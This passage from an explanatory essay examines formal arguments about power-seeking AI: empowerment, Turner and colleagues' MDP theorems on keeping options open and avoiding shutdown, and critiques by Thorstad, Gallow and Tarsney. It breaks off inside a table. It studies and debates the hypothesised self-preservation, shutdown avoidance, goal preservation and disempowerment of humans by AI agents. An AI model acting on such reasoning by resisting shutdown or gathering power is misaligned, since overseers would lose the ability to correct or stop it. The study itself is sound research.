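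Empowerment also gives large sets of options much more weight than the best-of-n calculation does. Going from one reachable state to two adds 1 bit of empowerment, and so does going from 512 to 1,024. If each state has a random value between 0 and 1, the first change raises the average value of the best outcome by 0.167 and the second by only 0.001.

The choice of horizon also matters. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent with 100 steps could reach every square of the maze from any other, so every square would have the same empowerment and the measure would not help the agent choose between them. They also acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal in a place where its empowerment is low. A terminal state has an empowerment of 0, so such an agent has a built-in reason to avoid shutdown, but this is not evidence that agents with other goals would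 avoid it.

Researchers have applied empowerment to language models. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses it to measure an agent's capability without setting a particular goal, on the grounds that more influence brings more reward on average if rewards are uniformly distributed. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies it to the user instead. It trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the important design decisions to the user, without trying to infer what the user wants.

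*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of how such an assistant could go wrong. A person has one of four goals and three steps to achieve it, and an assistant chooses between two interfaces. One is a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which allows 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. The other interface lets the person achieve any of the four goals with certainty. The person can reach one of the goals at one of the three steps, or never reach any, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches.

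Their version of empowerment counts whole histories, but counting only final states would give the same ranking, with 64 for the switches and 5 for the goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, so that none of the person's influence was useless by design. They ranked the states in each environment by empowerment and by a score that rises with the person's chances of achieving each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. Empowerment is a rough guide to whether people can get what they want, and a bad one when they don't care about much of what they can influence.

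### When fewer options are better

Keeping options open often lowers an agent's reward. In the best-of-n example, an agent that will learn the values before choosing should keep nine options if each one lowers its reward by 0.01, and only two if each lowers it by 0.1. Delay also makes rewards worth less. Suppose the agent could take one outcome now, worth 0.5 on average, or wait to see two outcomes and pick the better one. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, it should wait up to two steps, but not three. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that delay can mean missing a window of opportunity. Waiting can be better than acting now only if the agent expects to decide better later or expects the action itself to become more beneficial.

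The better the agent's best known option, the less it gains from keeping others. Suppose one option is certainly worth x, and a second has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 that the agent will learn before it chooses. The second option adds (1 − x)²/2 on average, which is 0.125 when x is 0.5, 0.005 when x is 0.9 and nothing when x is 1. An agent that already has the best possible outcome should therefore give up the alternatives for any extra reward. Sometimes the best option rules out all the others, as taking the reward of 1 does at the take-or-wait fork when γ is below 1/2.

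An agent may even pay to lose an option if other agents respond to what it is able to do. Suppose an agent asks for a loan. If it borrows and repays, it gains 2 and the lender gains 1. If it borrows and keeps the money, it gains 3 and the lender loses 1. A lender who expects the agent to keep the money will refuse, leaving both with 0. If the agent can make a binding promise to repay, it gets the loan and gains 2, so it should be willing to pay up to 2 to give up the option of keeping the money.

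In a Markov decision process with fixed rewards and probabilities, an extra action never lowers the best obtainable return, because the agent can ignore it. An extra option can hurt the agent when someone else's decision depends on it. For example, a lender may refuse a loan to an agent that would be free to keep the money. A binding promise to repay removes that option, but it helps the agent get the loan only if the lender can see that the promise is binding.

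## Theorems about power in Markov decision processes

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal should expect it to choose the option that leads to more possible outcomes. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of reasoning into theorems about Markov decision processes. They concluded that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad notes that most later theorems about power-seeking build on their model.

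### A fork with one outcome on the left and three on the right

Turner and colleagues take an MDP and remove the rewards, leaving the states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states. They ask which policies would be best under many different reward functions. Each function assigns a reward to every state, which the agent receives for each step it spends there.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads straight to a terminal state. Right leads to a junction, from which the agent can go to any of three other terminal states. The agent therefore has four possible futures.

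To compare futures without knowing the rewards, Turner and colleagues count the agent's visits to each state x, with later visits discounted:

visits to x = Σ γᵗ P(Sₜ = x), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

With γ at 0.9, the counts at the fork are:

| Course of action | Start | Left terminal state | Junction | Chosen terminal state on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Go right, then to one of the three | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

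Given a reward for each state, the return is the sum over all states of the state's count times its reward. An agent's options at a state are the different sets of counts that its policies can produce from there. The start of the fork has four options, the junction has three and each terminal state has one.

The theorems can ignore options that are never the only best choice under any reward function. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two states, alternating between them never beats staying in the better one.

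### How often right is the better choice

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If only the long-run average reward matters, the agent should head for the terminal state with the highest reward. Each of the four terminal states is equally likely to have it, so going right is best with probability 3/4.

At γ = 0, the agent compares only the two states it can reach on its next step, the left terminal state and the junction. Their rewards come from the same distribution, so going right is best with probability 1/2.

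For discount factors in between, let L be the reward of the left terminal state, J the reward of the junction and M the highest of the three terminal rewards on the right. Right is better when:

(1 − γ)J + γM > L

L is uniform between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below any number in that range is the number itself. The chance that right is better is therefore the average of the left side. J averages 1/2 and M averages 3/4, which gives:

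P(right is best) = (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

The probability of going right is 0.625 at γ = 0.5 and 0.725 at γ = 0.9. An agent that ignores later rewards has no tendency to go right, and the tendency grows steadily as the agent gives them more weight.

Alexander Turner gives a similar example in the essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, where an agent can eat candy now or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. The essay also describes a position in tic-tac-toe where every move but one ends the game, and the remaining move can lead to five other final boards. If each final board has a random reward that repeats forever and the agent cares a lot about the future, the move that continues the game is best for 50% of goals, and each of the other moves is best for 10%.

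### POWER

Philosophers often describe power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues measure this ability by averaging the best obtainable return over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the best return from state s under reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for state s, because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The discount weights on later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front converts the remaining return into an average reward per step.

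When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. The junction has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of the start approaches 4/5, the average of the highest of four.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average. Because this definition only compares actions, an action can seek POWER even if the agent loses POWER by taking it. A far-sighted agent that goes right moves from a POWER of about 4/5 to 3/4 and then to 1/2, losing POWER at every step, but it loses less on the first step than it would by going left. An agent that always preserved as much POWER as possible would never settle in the terminal state it wanted.

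POWER-seeking and optimal action can also differ. The junction's POWER is 3/4 at every discount factor, even at γ = 0, where going right is the better choice only half the time.

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER suits MDPs better than empowerment does, partly because measuring empowerment requires choosing an arbitrary number of steps. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment alternates as that number switches between odd and even, while its POWER converges as γ approaches 1.

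But POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all reward only the left terminal state, that state has the maximum POWER. To say that it has less POWER than the junction, Turner and colleagues needed a comparison that doesn't depend on one distribution of reward functions.

### What "most" means

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. For example, if the four terminal states at the fork have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to arrange those rewards. For long-run average reward, left is best in the 6 arrangements that put the 4 on the left, and right is best in the other 18.

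A statement such as "right is optimal for most reward functions" means that within every orbit, at least as many arrangements favour right as favour left. The definition also applies to probability distributions over reward functions, which covers cases where the observer is unsure of the rewards.

This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because the two sides can be equal. For example, if every state has the same reward, there is only one arrangement, and the two directions tie. To get a strict result, the theorems add the condition that the larger set contains an extra option that is the only best choice for some reward function. Right then beats left in at least one orbit.

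The proof works by swapping rewards. If left is strictly best for long-run average reward under some arrangement, the highest reward is on the left. Swapping the reward of the left terminal state with that of one on the right moves the highest reward to the right, so right becomes best. Repeating the swap restores the original arrangement, so two different arrangements that favour left can't turn into the same arrangement that favours right. At least as many arrangements must therefore favour right as favour left.

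A single swap proves only that at least as many arrangements favour right as favour left. At the fork, three terminal states lie to the right, so three swaps are possible. Each turns an arrangement that favours left into a different one that favours right, so arrangements favouring right outnumber those favouring left by at least 3 to 1. Turner and colleagues left open whether more swaps always imply a stronger tendency. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, later set lower bounds on the tendency's strength, which rise with the amount of power at stake.

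### The theorems

Proposition 6.9 applies at every discount factor. It compares two actions, where the options after the first include a copy of the options after the second, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every set of visit counts for the second action into one for the first. For most reward functions, the first action then leads to at least as much POWER and is at least as likely to be optimal. The proposition also requires that the two courses of action not interfere with each other. In particular, the agent must have no other way to reach the states that lie beyond the two actions.

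In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, and it can't leave the room it chooses. Each room has an entrance and two inner squares, and the agent can move between the inner squares. It can stay on either inner square in the right room, but on only one in the left room. Every path through the left room has a counterpart in the right room. With uniform random rewards and γ = 0.9, the POWER is 0.67 on an inner square in the right room, 0.59 on the inner square in the left room where the agent can stay, and 0.5 after shutdown.

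The one-against-three fork doesn't meet the conditions of Proposition 6.9, because the agent reaches a terminal state in one step on the left and two on the right, and no swap of states can remove the extra step through the junction. Suppose the six states, including the start, have rewards of −1, −10, −100, −1,000, −10,000 and −100,000 in some order. At γ = 0.9, right is best in only 324 of the 720 arrangements, or 45%, because a very negative reward at the junction can outweigh a better destination. For long-run average reward, the junction's reward doesn't matter, and right is best in 540 arrangements, or 75%.

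Theorem 6.13 covers cases like this because it concerns only long-run average reward. It applies to the long-run patterns of state visits that the agent can settle into, such as staying in one state or circling through several. Suppose one set of patterns contains a copy of another set, and any pattern outside both sets that could be the only best choice shares no state with the patterns in them. Then, for most reward functions, the best long-run pattern is at least as likely to be in the larger set as in the smaller one. The theorem is easier to apply than Proposition 6.9 because the routes to those patterns can differ.

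Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state where an agent can stay forever. If the agent could instead stay forever in some other state, ending up outside the first state is, for most reward functions, at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in it. If there are at least three such states, the comparison is strict in the sense described above.

### From the corollary to shutdown

Researchers often model shutdown as a terminal state, so an agent that does best in the long run by staying in other states must never enter it. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that policies optimal for long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. If shutdown is one of 1,000 terminal states with independent, identically distributed rewards, it is the best destination for only one goal in 1,000.

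The same argument doesn't show that the agent avoids a state it can leave. For example, a robot might be able to stand in the middle of a room forever. By the corollary, most goals don't make that spot the best place to stay, but the robot may still pass through it.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, with the usual score removed. In one position, the player dies if it goes left but can reach thousands of other long-run patterns by going elsewhere. Not going left is therefore optimal for most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

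Shutdown has its own random reward in this argument, whereas Sutton and Barto give terminal states a reward of 0. The conclusion also requires that the agent can avoid shutdown. An agent whose actions can't affect its off switch gains nothing from the other 999 terminal states.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent sees the full state. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they acknowledge that many real tasks are only partly observable and that trained agents are rarely optimal.

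POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally, even when it would be very unlikely to find the optimal policy. There is some policy under which a person buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win. Turner and colleagues give an example with an enormous number of actions. One state leads easily to two terminal states. Another leads to three, but two of these can each be reached by only one action, which an agent would almost never find by trial and error. With uniform random rewards, the second state has the higher POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that knows only the easy routes can expect 2/3 from the first state and 1/2 from the second. A variant of POWER based on the policies an agent can actually find would rank the first state higher.

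An action that leads to a state with more POWER isn't always optimal for more goals. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so large gains for a few goals can outweigh small losses for many. If three equally likely goals give one state values of 9, 5 and 5 and another state values of 0, 6 and 6, the first state has the higher average but the second is better for two of the three goals.

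Whether a subgoal is useful also depends on what else the agent can do. To reach a random point on Earth, most people would start by driving to an airport. But as *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* points out, someone whose private jet could take off from anywhere would have no reason to go to an airport.

The definition of "most" counts every arrangement of rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some arrangements than others, and that they usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad builds much of his criticism on this point.

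### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity depends on many agents seeking enough power to disempower people permanently. Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues argue instead that agents would resist shutdown. That claim could explain why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that any agent would try.

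Seeking POWER doesn't show this either. An agent with more POWER is better able to achieve a range of goals, and Thorstad points out that its own goal could be to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

One reply is that people control the off switch, so an agent that disables it takes some power from them. If the agent can reach the three terminal states on the right only by disabling the switch, doing so is optimal for three quarters of the goals in the random-reward example. But disabling the switch is far less than taking permanent control over humanity, and an agent might avoid shutdown in a less drastic way, such as persuading its operators to let it finish.

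A stronger reply uses the example of a real-time strategy game, from John Wentworth's review of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. Players can build or destroy almost anything if they have the resources, so over a long game the stock of resources determines most of what can happen. Players with very different aims will therefore compete for the same few resources. This would connect keeping options open with taking things from others.

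The theorems do not contain this argument. Wentworth notes that an ordinary MDP treats the whole state of the world as one object, which makes it hard to describe resources or several agents competing for them. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

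The theorems could apply directly to disempowerment if taking control let an agent reach many more outcomes than cooperating did. For example, if 90 terminal states could be reached only by taking control and 10 only by cooperating, and rewards were random and independent, taking control would be best for 90% of goals. Turner's essay suggests that cooperation with humans occupies a relatively small part of the possible future, but this is a claim about the world that needs to be defended. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might remove options because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

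Thorstad's objection therefore holds against the theorems as Turner and colleagues proved them. The resource argument is a plausible way to extend them, but it needs premises about how people and agents affect one another's options.

### A large place where nothing happens

Thorstad next objects that the counting argument leads to an absurd result. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each of these states corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

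If Dreamland is large enough, its options include copies of those in both rooms of Turner and colleagues' example, so entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Likewise, if Dreamland replaces the left terminal state at the fork and has 97 states where the agent can stay, the best long-run destination is in Dreamland with probability 97/100.

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If they accept that agents would enter Dreamland, they must also accept that designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, they give up the state-counting argument that agents would avoid shutdown.

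The first half of the dilemma is weaker than the second. Dreamland's size alone would not attract a particular agent. An agent whose highest reward is in one of the three terminal states on the right would still go there even if Dreamland had a million states. "Most reward functions" favour Dreamland only because most arrangements put the highest reward inside it. Adding Dreamland to an environment does not rearrange the rewards of the agents already there, so defenders can accept the mathematical result without accepting that designers have found a remedy.

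But this reply also weakens the argument about shutdown. Although shutdown is one state among many and Dreamland has many states, those counts don't cause a particular agent to avoid shutdown or enter Dreamland. They predict its behaviour only if its rewards resemble a random arrangement.

Defenders can answer the other half by counting only outcomes that differ in ways an agent is likely to care about. If all the sheep-counting states share one random reward, Dreamland counts as a single outcome, and going right is again best with probability 3/4. Or suppose the reward for counting sheep is never above 0.1, while the rewards for the three outcomes on the right still range from 0 to 1. Dreamland can then be best only if all three of those rewards are below 0.1, which happens one time in 1,000, however large Dreamland is.

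This is a sensible way to repair the argument, but it requires assumptions about what agents value, and those assumptions must also apply outside Dreamland. An agent may not care about the differences between most of the outcomes it could reach by staying active, and then those outcomes should not count separately either. Thorstad's example shows that the number of states in a model is not enough to predict shutdown avoidance, since the modeller can change that number without changing anything the agent cares about. The example does not show that shutdown avoidance is easy to prevent.

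### Rearranged goals and actual agents

Even with a sensible way of counting outcomes, the theorems describe what would happen if someone rearranged an agent's rewards. Thorstad objects that we can learn little from this about the agent itself, because it acts on the rewards it has.

In his example with the two rooms, an agent assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each inner square in the left room, 1 to each inner square in the right room and 0 to the other three states. The agent shuts itself down, but it would go right if shutdown and one of the squares on the right swapped values. For long-run average reward, only about 19% of all the arrangements of these eight values make shutdown the single best choice, but the agent still chooses it because its actual values favour it.

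Thorstad doubts that slightly different training would have given the agent one of the other arrangements. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of arrangements that favour crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime.

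Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that because the theorems assume almost nothing about how people choose rewards, they can show that designers need to exercise some judgement, but not what happens when they do.

The best reply is that counting arrangements is a reasonable starting point for an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals, and Tarsney's random goals represent this kind of ignorance. Turner and colleagues also limit their claim to cases without prior information, and add that rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify. On this view, the theorems describe what to expect where design and training fail to control the outcome.

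To see how much this reply supports, suppose designers want the agent at the fork to go left, and training gives it the intended goal 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, it gets a random arrangement of rewards. If the agent maximizes long-run average reward, it goes right with probability 0.1 × 3/4, or 7.5%. With 999 terminal states on the right instead of three, the probability rises only to about 10%. When there are many outcomes on the right, the probability depends almost entirely on how often training fails.

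The calculation also assumes that failures produce random goals. The agents that collected too many keys failed in a systematic way, by pursuing something that had been correlated with reward during training. Such failures could make power-seeking more or less common than a count of arrangements suggests. For example, if gaining resources or staying active often helped an agent during training, a faulty goal might favour those things more than a random goal would.

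Thorstad's comparison with a decent person is also limited. He trusts his own values because he knows something about how people develop them, but he and his opponents disagree about whether training shapes an AI system's goals as reliably, and the comparison does not settle that question. His objection shows that the theorems do not support a prediction about trained agents, but it does not show that the prediction is false.

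In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the essay "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorems assume that an agent acts optimally for a given reward function, but training uses rewards to change a policy, and the resulting agent may not pursue those rewards.

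## Power in decision trees: Gallow and Tarsney

Turner and colleagues' theorems cover only goals that a designer could write as rewards for states, with the rewards adding up over time. Some simple goals don't fit this form. Suppose an agent has two chances to ring a bell and wants to ring it exactly once. If each ring earns a positive reward, the agent does best by ringing twice, and if each ring earns a negative reward, it does best by not ringing at all. No fixed reward for ringing makes one ring the best choice, although a designer could solve this by including the number of rings so far in the state.

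A decision tree avoids the problem. It is a diagram of choices and chance events in which every path ends in a final outcome, and the agent can rank those outcomes in any order. Tarsney uses decision trees instead of MDPs partly for this reason, and partly because Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of situations, while the earlier theorems make specific assumptions about the environment. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) also uses general decision theory. Both philosophers ask what an observer could predict about an agent whose goal was picked at random, but they disagree about survival and resources.

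### Random desires in a single choice

Gallow describes an agent's desires with a number D(W) for each *world* W, a way that everything might turn out. The agent picks the action A with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) D(W), summing over all worlds W

P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent takes action A. The observer does not know D and treats its value for each world as random. These values all have the same average, are equally likely to fall above or below it, and are independent of one another.

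He usually assumes that a world includes the agent's choice, so two different actions can never lead to the same world. He calls this a *grand-world* decision. This assumption allows for an agent that wants to calculate digits of π and would rather not interrupt the work to seize resources. In a *small-world* decision, the agent can reach the same world by different actions.

His first result about random desires is that the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions with different expected consequences. This is because any desires that favour the first action can be turned into equally likely desires that favour the second by reflecting each value about the average, so that a world valued 2 above the average becomes one valued 2 below it.

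With three or more actions, the odds can be uneven. If the values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread for every world, an action's chance of being best rises with this quantity:

‖P_A‖ = √[Σ P_A(W)²]

It is 1 for an action with a certain result, 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds, and 0.5 when four worlds are equally likely. An action with an uncertain result averages several random values, so its expected utility tends to be close to the average. A certain result is therefore more often the best or the worst option. If an agent chooses between one certain result and two separate coin tosses, the certain result is best 37% of the time and each coin toss is best 32% of the time.

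The first of Gallow's three biases is a tendency to leave less to chance. He doubts that it favours the subgoals on Bostrom's list. An agent can't easily predict what it will do after improving its own intelligence, so the bias may count against self-improvement. A plan to eliminate humanity might make the distant future more predictable, but its results would also depend on how people fought back.

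### What changes when the agent will choose again

His other two biases appear only when the agent has later choices. In one of his examples, an agent is offered a different prize each day. It can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes, the agent knows what they are, and their values are random and independent. The first prize has a 10% chance of being the best, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 90%.

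Gallow shows that two kinds of agent have this bias towards more choices. A *resolute* agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and most plans begin with waiting. A *sophisticated* agent works out what it will choose later and takes that as given, so it compares the first prize with the best of the rest. The two can behave differently if the agent expects to depart from its plan, but they behave the same way in the prize game.

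The remaining bias is towards preserving desires. Suppose an agent will choose between a and b, but can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it cares only about which of the two it gets, changing its desires is worse when it now prefers b and makes no difference otherwise. In the grand-world version, it might also care about the change itself. It then compares getting a with changed desires to the better of the two outcomes it can reach with its present desires. If the values of these three outcomes are independent and have the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two thirds of the time.

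This bias has the same source as the bias towards more choices. From the agent's present point of view, changing its desires reduces the number of outcomes from two to one. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

### Why survival does not follow

Gallow argues that a bias towards choices need not imply a bias towards survival, even though having more choices usually requires staying alive. In his example, a game of Russian roulette, the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If it survives pulling the trigger, it gets the same choice again.

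Suppose the agent can pull the trigger at most twice. There are five possible outcomes: stopping at once, dying on the first pull, stopping after one pull, dying on the second pull, and surviving both. If the agent's desires for these outcomes are independent and normally distributed, it pulls the trigger the first time with probability 64%. If both pulls were harmless, the probability would be 67%, so the risk of death makes little difference.

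The result depends on two features of the example. First, death is like any other outcome under the random desires, so the agent is as likely to value it highly as to dread it. Second, the safe option leaves the agent with nothing further to choose, whereas people who expect AI systems to protect themselves usually imagine that survival keeps other choices open. Suppose instead that a living agent will choose among ten outcomes, whether it stayed safe or survived one pull of the trigger. If it cares only about whether it dies and, if not, which outcome it gets, staying safe is better unless death is the best of the eleven outcomes, so it is better with probability 10/11. A bias towards later choices therefore does not always protect survival, but it often will when those choices depend on being alive.

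Gallow argues against a general bias towards gathering resources on the grounds that gathering them has costs. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to gather resources or invent technology. Some people reply that doing these things would cost a superintelligent agent very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. He adds that having more options can itself be a burden, since the agent has to spend longer deciding and may provoke rivals.

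He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. A bias towards eliminating humanity could be equally slight, and he argues that the direction of any such bias is unclear.

### The dispute about single choices

A commenter on Gallow's LessWrong draft objected that single choices are irrelevant, because instrumental convergence is about an agent putting itself in a better position to pursue its goals later. Gallow replied that a resolute agent makes only one choice, between complete plans, so the results for single choices still apply to it. Plans that begin by seeking power have an advantage because there are more of them, but they also tend to leave more to chance. He did not know which effect would be larger.

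A simple case shows how the two effects combine. Suppose one first action has a single, certain result, while another improves the agent's technology and leaves it with nine plans. If all the plans had certain results, improving technology would be best with probability 90%. If each plan instead had its own four equally likely outcomes, the probability would fall to about 76%. It could never fall below 50%, because the certain result would have to be better than all nine plans, and it is better than any given one only half the time.

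When both first actions leave a choice, the agent can favor the one that leaves fewer plans. Suppose it can keep its present technology and choose between two certain results, or improve it and choose among nine plans so unpredictable that each has an expected utility close to the average. At least one of the two certain results is above average with probability 3/4, so the agent usually keeps its present technology.

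In a follow-up in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, the commenter separated two questions. The first is whether an agent prefers a particular plan of a million small changes to a particular plan that improves technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. If the agent's desires are random, either preference is equally likely. The second, which is the one that matters for instrumental convergence, is whether the best of all plans begins by improving technology. That could be true for almost every set of desires.

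The distinction is correct, and the prize game illustrates it. Half the time the first prize is better than the second, yet the best plan usually begins by waiting. But how often the best plan begins with technology depends on what the observer treats as random. Suppose the world is a single number that starts at 0, and the agent has three steps. The agent can make three small edits, each adding 1, subtracting 1 or changing nothing. Or it can use the first step for technology and then make two large edits, each adding 3, subtracting 3 or changing nothing.

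| What the agent cares about | Small edits are best | Technology is best | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole route, with an independent value for each | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| The final number, with an independent value for each | 44% | 22% | 33% |
| Getting the number as high, or as low, as possible | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the first row, small edits offer 27 routes and large edits offer 9. In the second, small edits can reach seven final numbers and large edits can reach five, three of which small edits can also reach. In the last row, the agent wants to get as far as it can in one direction, and large edits can reach 6 while small edits can reach only 3. This last goal gives similar worlds similar values, which Gallow rules out by assuming that one world's value gives no information about another's. Many ordinary goals also value similar worlds similarly, so his results may understate how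 useful technology and resources are. Measuring by how much would require defending a different distribution of desires.

### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney makes fewer assumptions about random goals. There are at least three possible outcomes, and the agent gives each a utility between 0 and 1. The utilities can depend on one another, but the observer's probabilities must meet three conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not change how likely an assignment of utilities is, every range of assignments must have a probability above zero, and the agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others.

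A *lottery* is a list of probabilities for the final outcomes. Each strategy an agent could follow from some point in the tree produces one lottery, and the agent's power at that point is the range of lotteries it can produce. Suppose it has to choose between a position that a given measure ranks higher and one that it ranks lower. Tarsney defines three grades of instrumental convergence for such a measure:

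- *Weak*: the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position.
- *Strict*: the agent is more likely to choose the higher position.
- *Absolute*: the agent chooses the higher position with probability 1.

Each has to hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions.

His simplest measure of power is *inclusion*. One position has more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. According to Proposition 1, power in this sense is strictly convergent but not absolutely convergent. For example, suppose one path leads to a choice between two outcomes and another leads to a choice among those two and a third. Barring ties, the third outcome is best with probability 1/3, and the agent then takes the second path. Otherwise it is indifferent and tosses a coin. Overall, it takes the second path with probability 2/3.

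A stricter measure, *interiority*, requires the larger set of lotteries to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. From any lottery in the weaker position, an agent in the stronger position can move a little probability from any outcome to any other that it prefers. Suppose the weaker position gives three outcomes equal chances. In the stronger position, the agent can raise any one of them to 40%, leaving the others at 30%. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes gains by going to the stronger position, and according to Proposition 2, power in this sense is absolutely convergent.

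"Absolute" describes how likely the choice is, and the gain can be small. In this example, the gain is a tenth of the difference between the best utility and the average one. An agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 would have an expected utility of 0.4 instead of 0.33, so it would accept up to a 1 in 6 chance of ending up with one of the worthless outcomes to reach the stronger position. An agent with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 would accept only about a 5% chance of the worst outcome.

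Tarsney argues that these measures cover several items on Bostrom's list. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. A living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so it has at least as much power. Free information can't shrink the set of available lotteries, as in Good's theorem. Money, energy or computing power would count as power by interiority if they helped with every possible goal, though he acknowledges that this assumption is quite an idealisation.

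Tarsney's argument about survival works only if being dead and being alive but idle count as the same outcome. In Gallow's grand worlds, they are different outcomes, and in general no lottery available after one action is available after another, so neither inclusion nor interiority can rank two actions. Much of the disagreement about survival therefore comes from how finely each philosopher describes outcomes.

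Tarsney considers something similar in discussing agents that care about their own actions as well as the results. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power would not seek it, so no subgoal could be absolutely convergent. He suggests that weaker grades of convergence might still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

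### More power, but not the likelier choice

Real choices usually close off some possibilities and open others, so inclusion and interiority seldom apply. Tarsney considers a looser measure, *permuted inclusion*, which allows relabelling the outcomes before comparing the sets, much as Turner and colleagues rearrange rewards. By this measure, a choice between outcomes 2 and 3 gives more power than outcome 1 alone.

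According to Proposition 3, power in this sense is weakly but not strictly convergent. In his counterexample, going up leads to a single lottery, and going down leads to a choice between two.

| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones. Going down therefore offers a relabelled copy of everything available by going up, plus an extra lottery, so it has more power.

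The probability of outcome 3 is the same in all three lotteries, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers outcome 1 or outcome 2. If it prefers outcome 1, it goes up, because both lower lotteries make that outcome less likely. If it prefers outcome 2, it goes down and picks the second lottery. The two preferences are equally likely, so the agent is no more likely to go down than up.

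The extra lottery has value only for agents that would have gone down without it. An agent that prefers outcome 2 gains a third of the difference between its two utilities by going down instead of up, compared with a sixth without the extra lottery. An average over many goals, such as POWER, would include this improvement, but the improvement does not change which way any agent goes. Tarsney restores strict convergence by combining relabelling with interiority, though the combined measure applies to fewer choices.

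### Choices that power cannot rank

A single score for power would let an observer rank every pair of positions. One candidate is the highest probability with which an agent can bring about an event, averaged over all possible events. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking of this kind is even weakly convergent unless the observer knows more about the agent's goals.

The proof compares two kinds of influence over ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

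| Agent's goal | Eliminate one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
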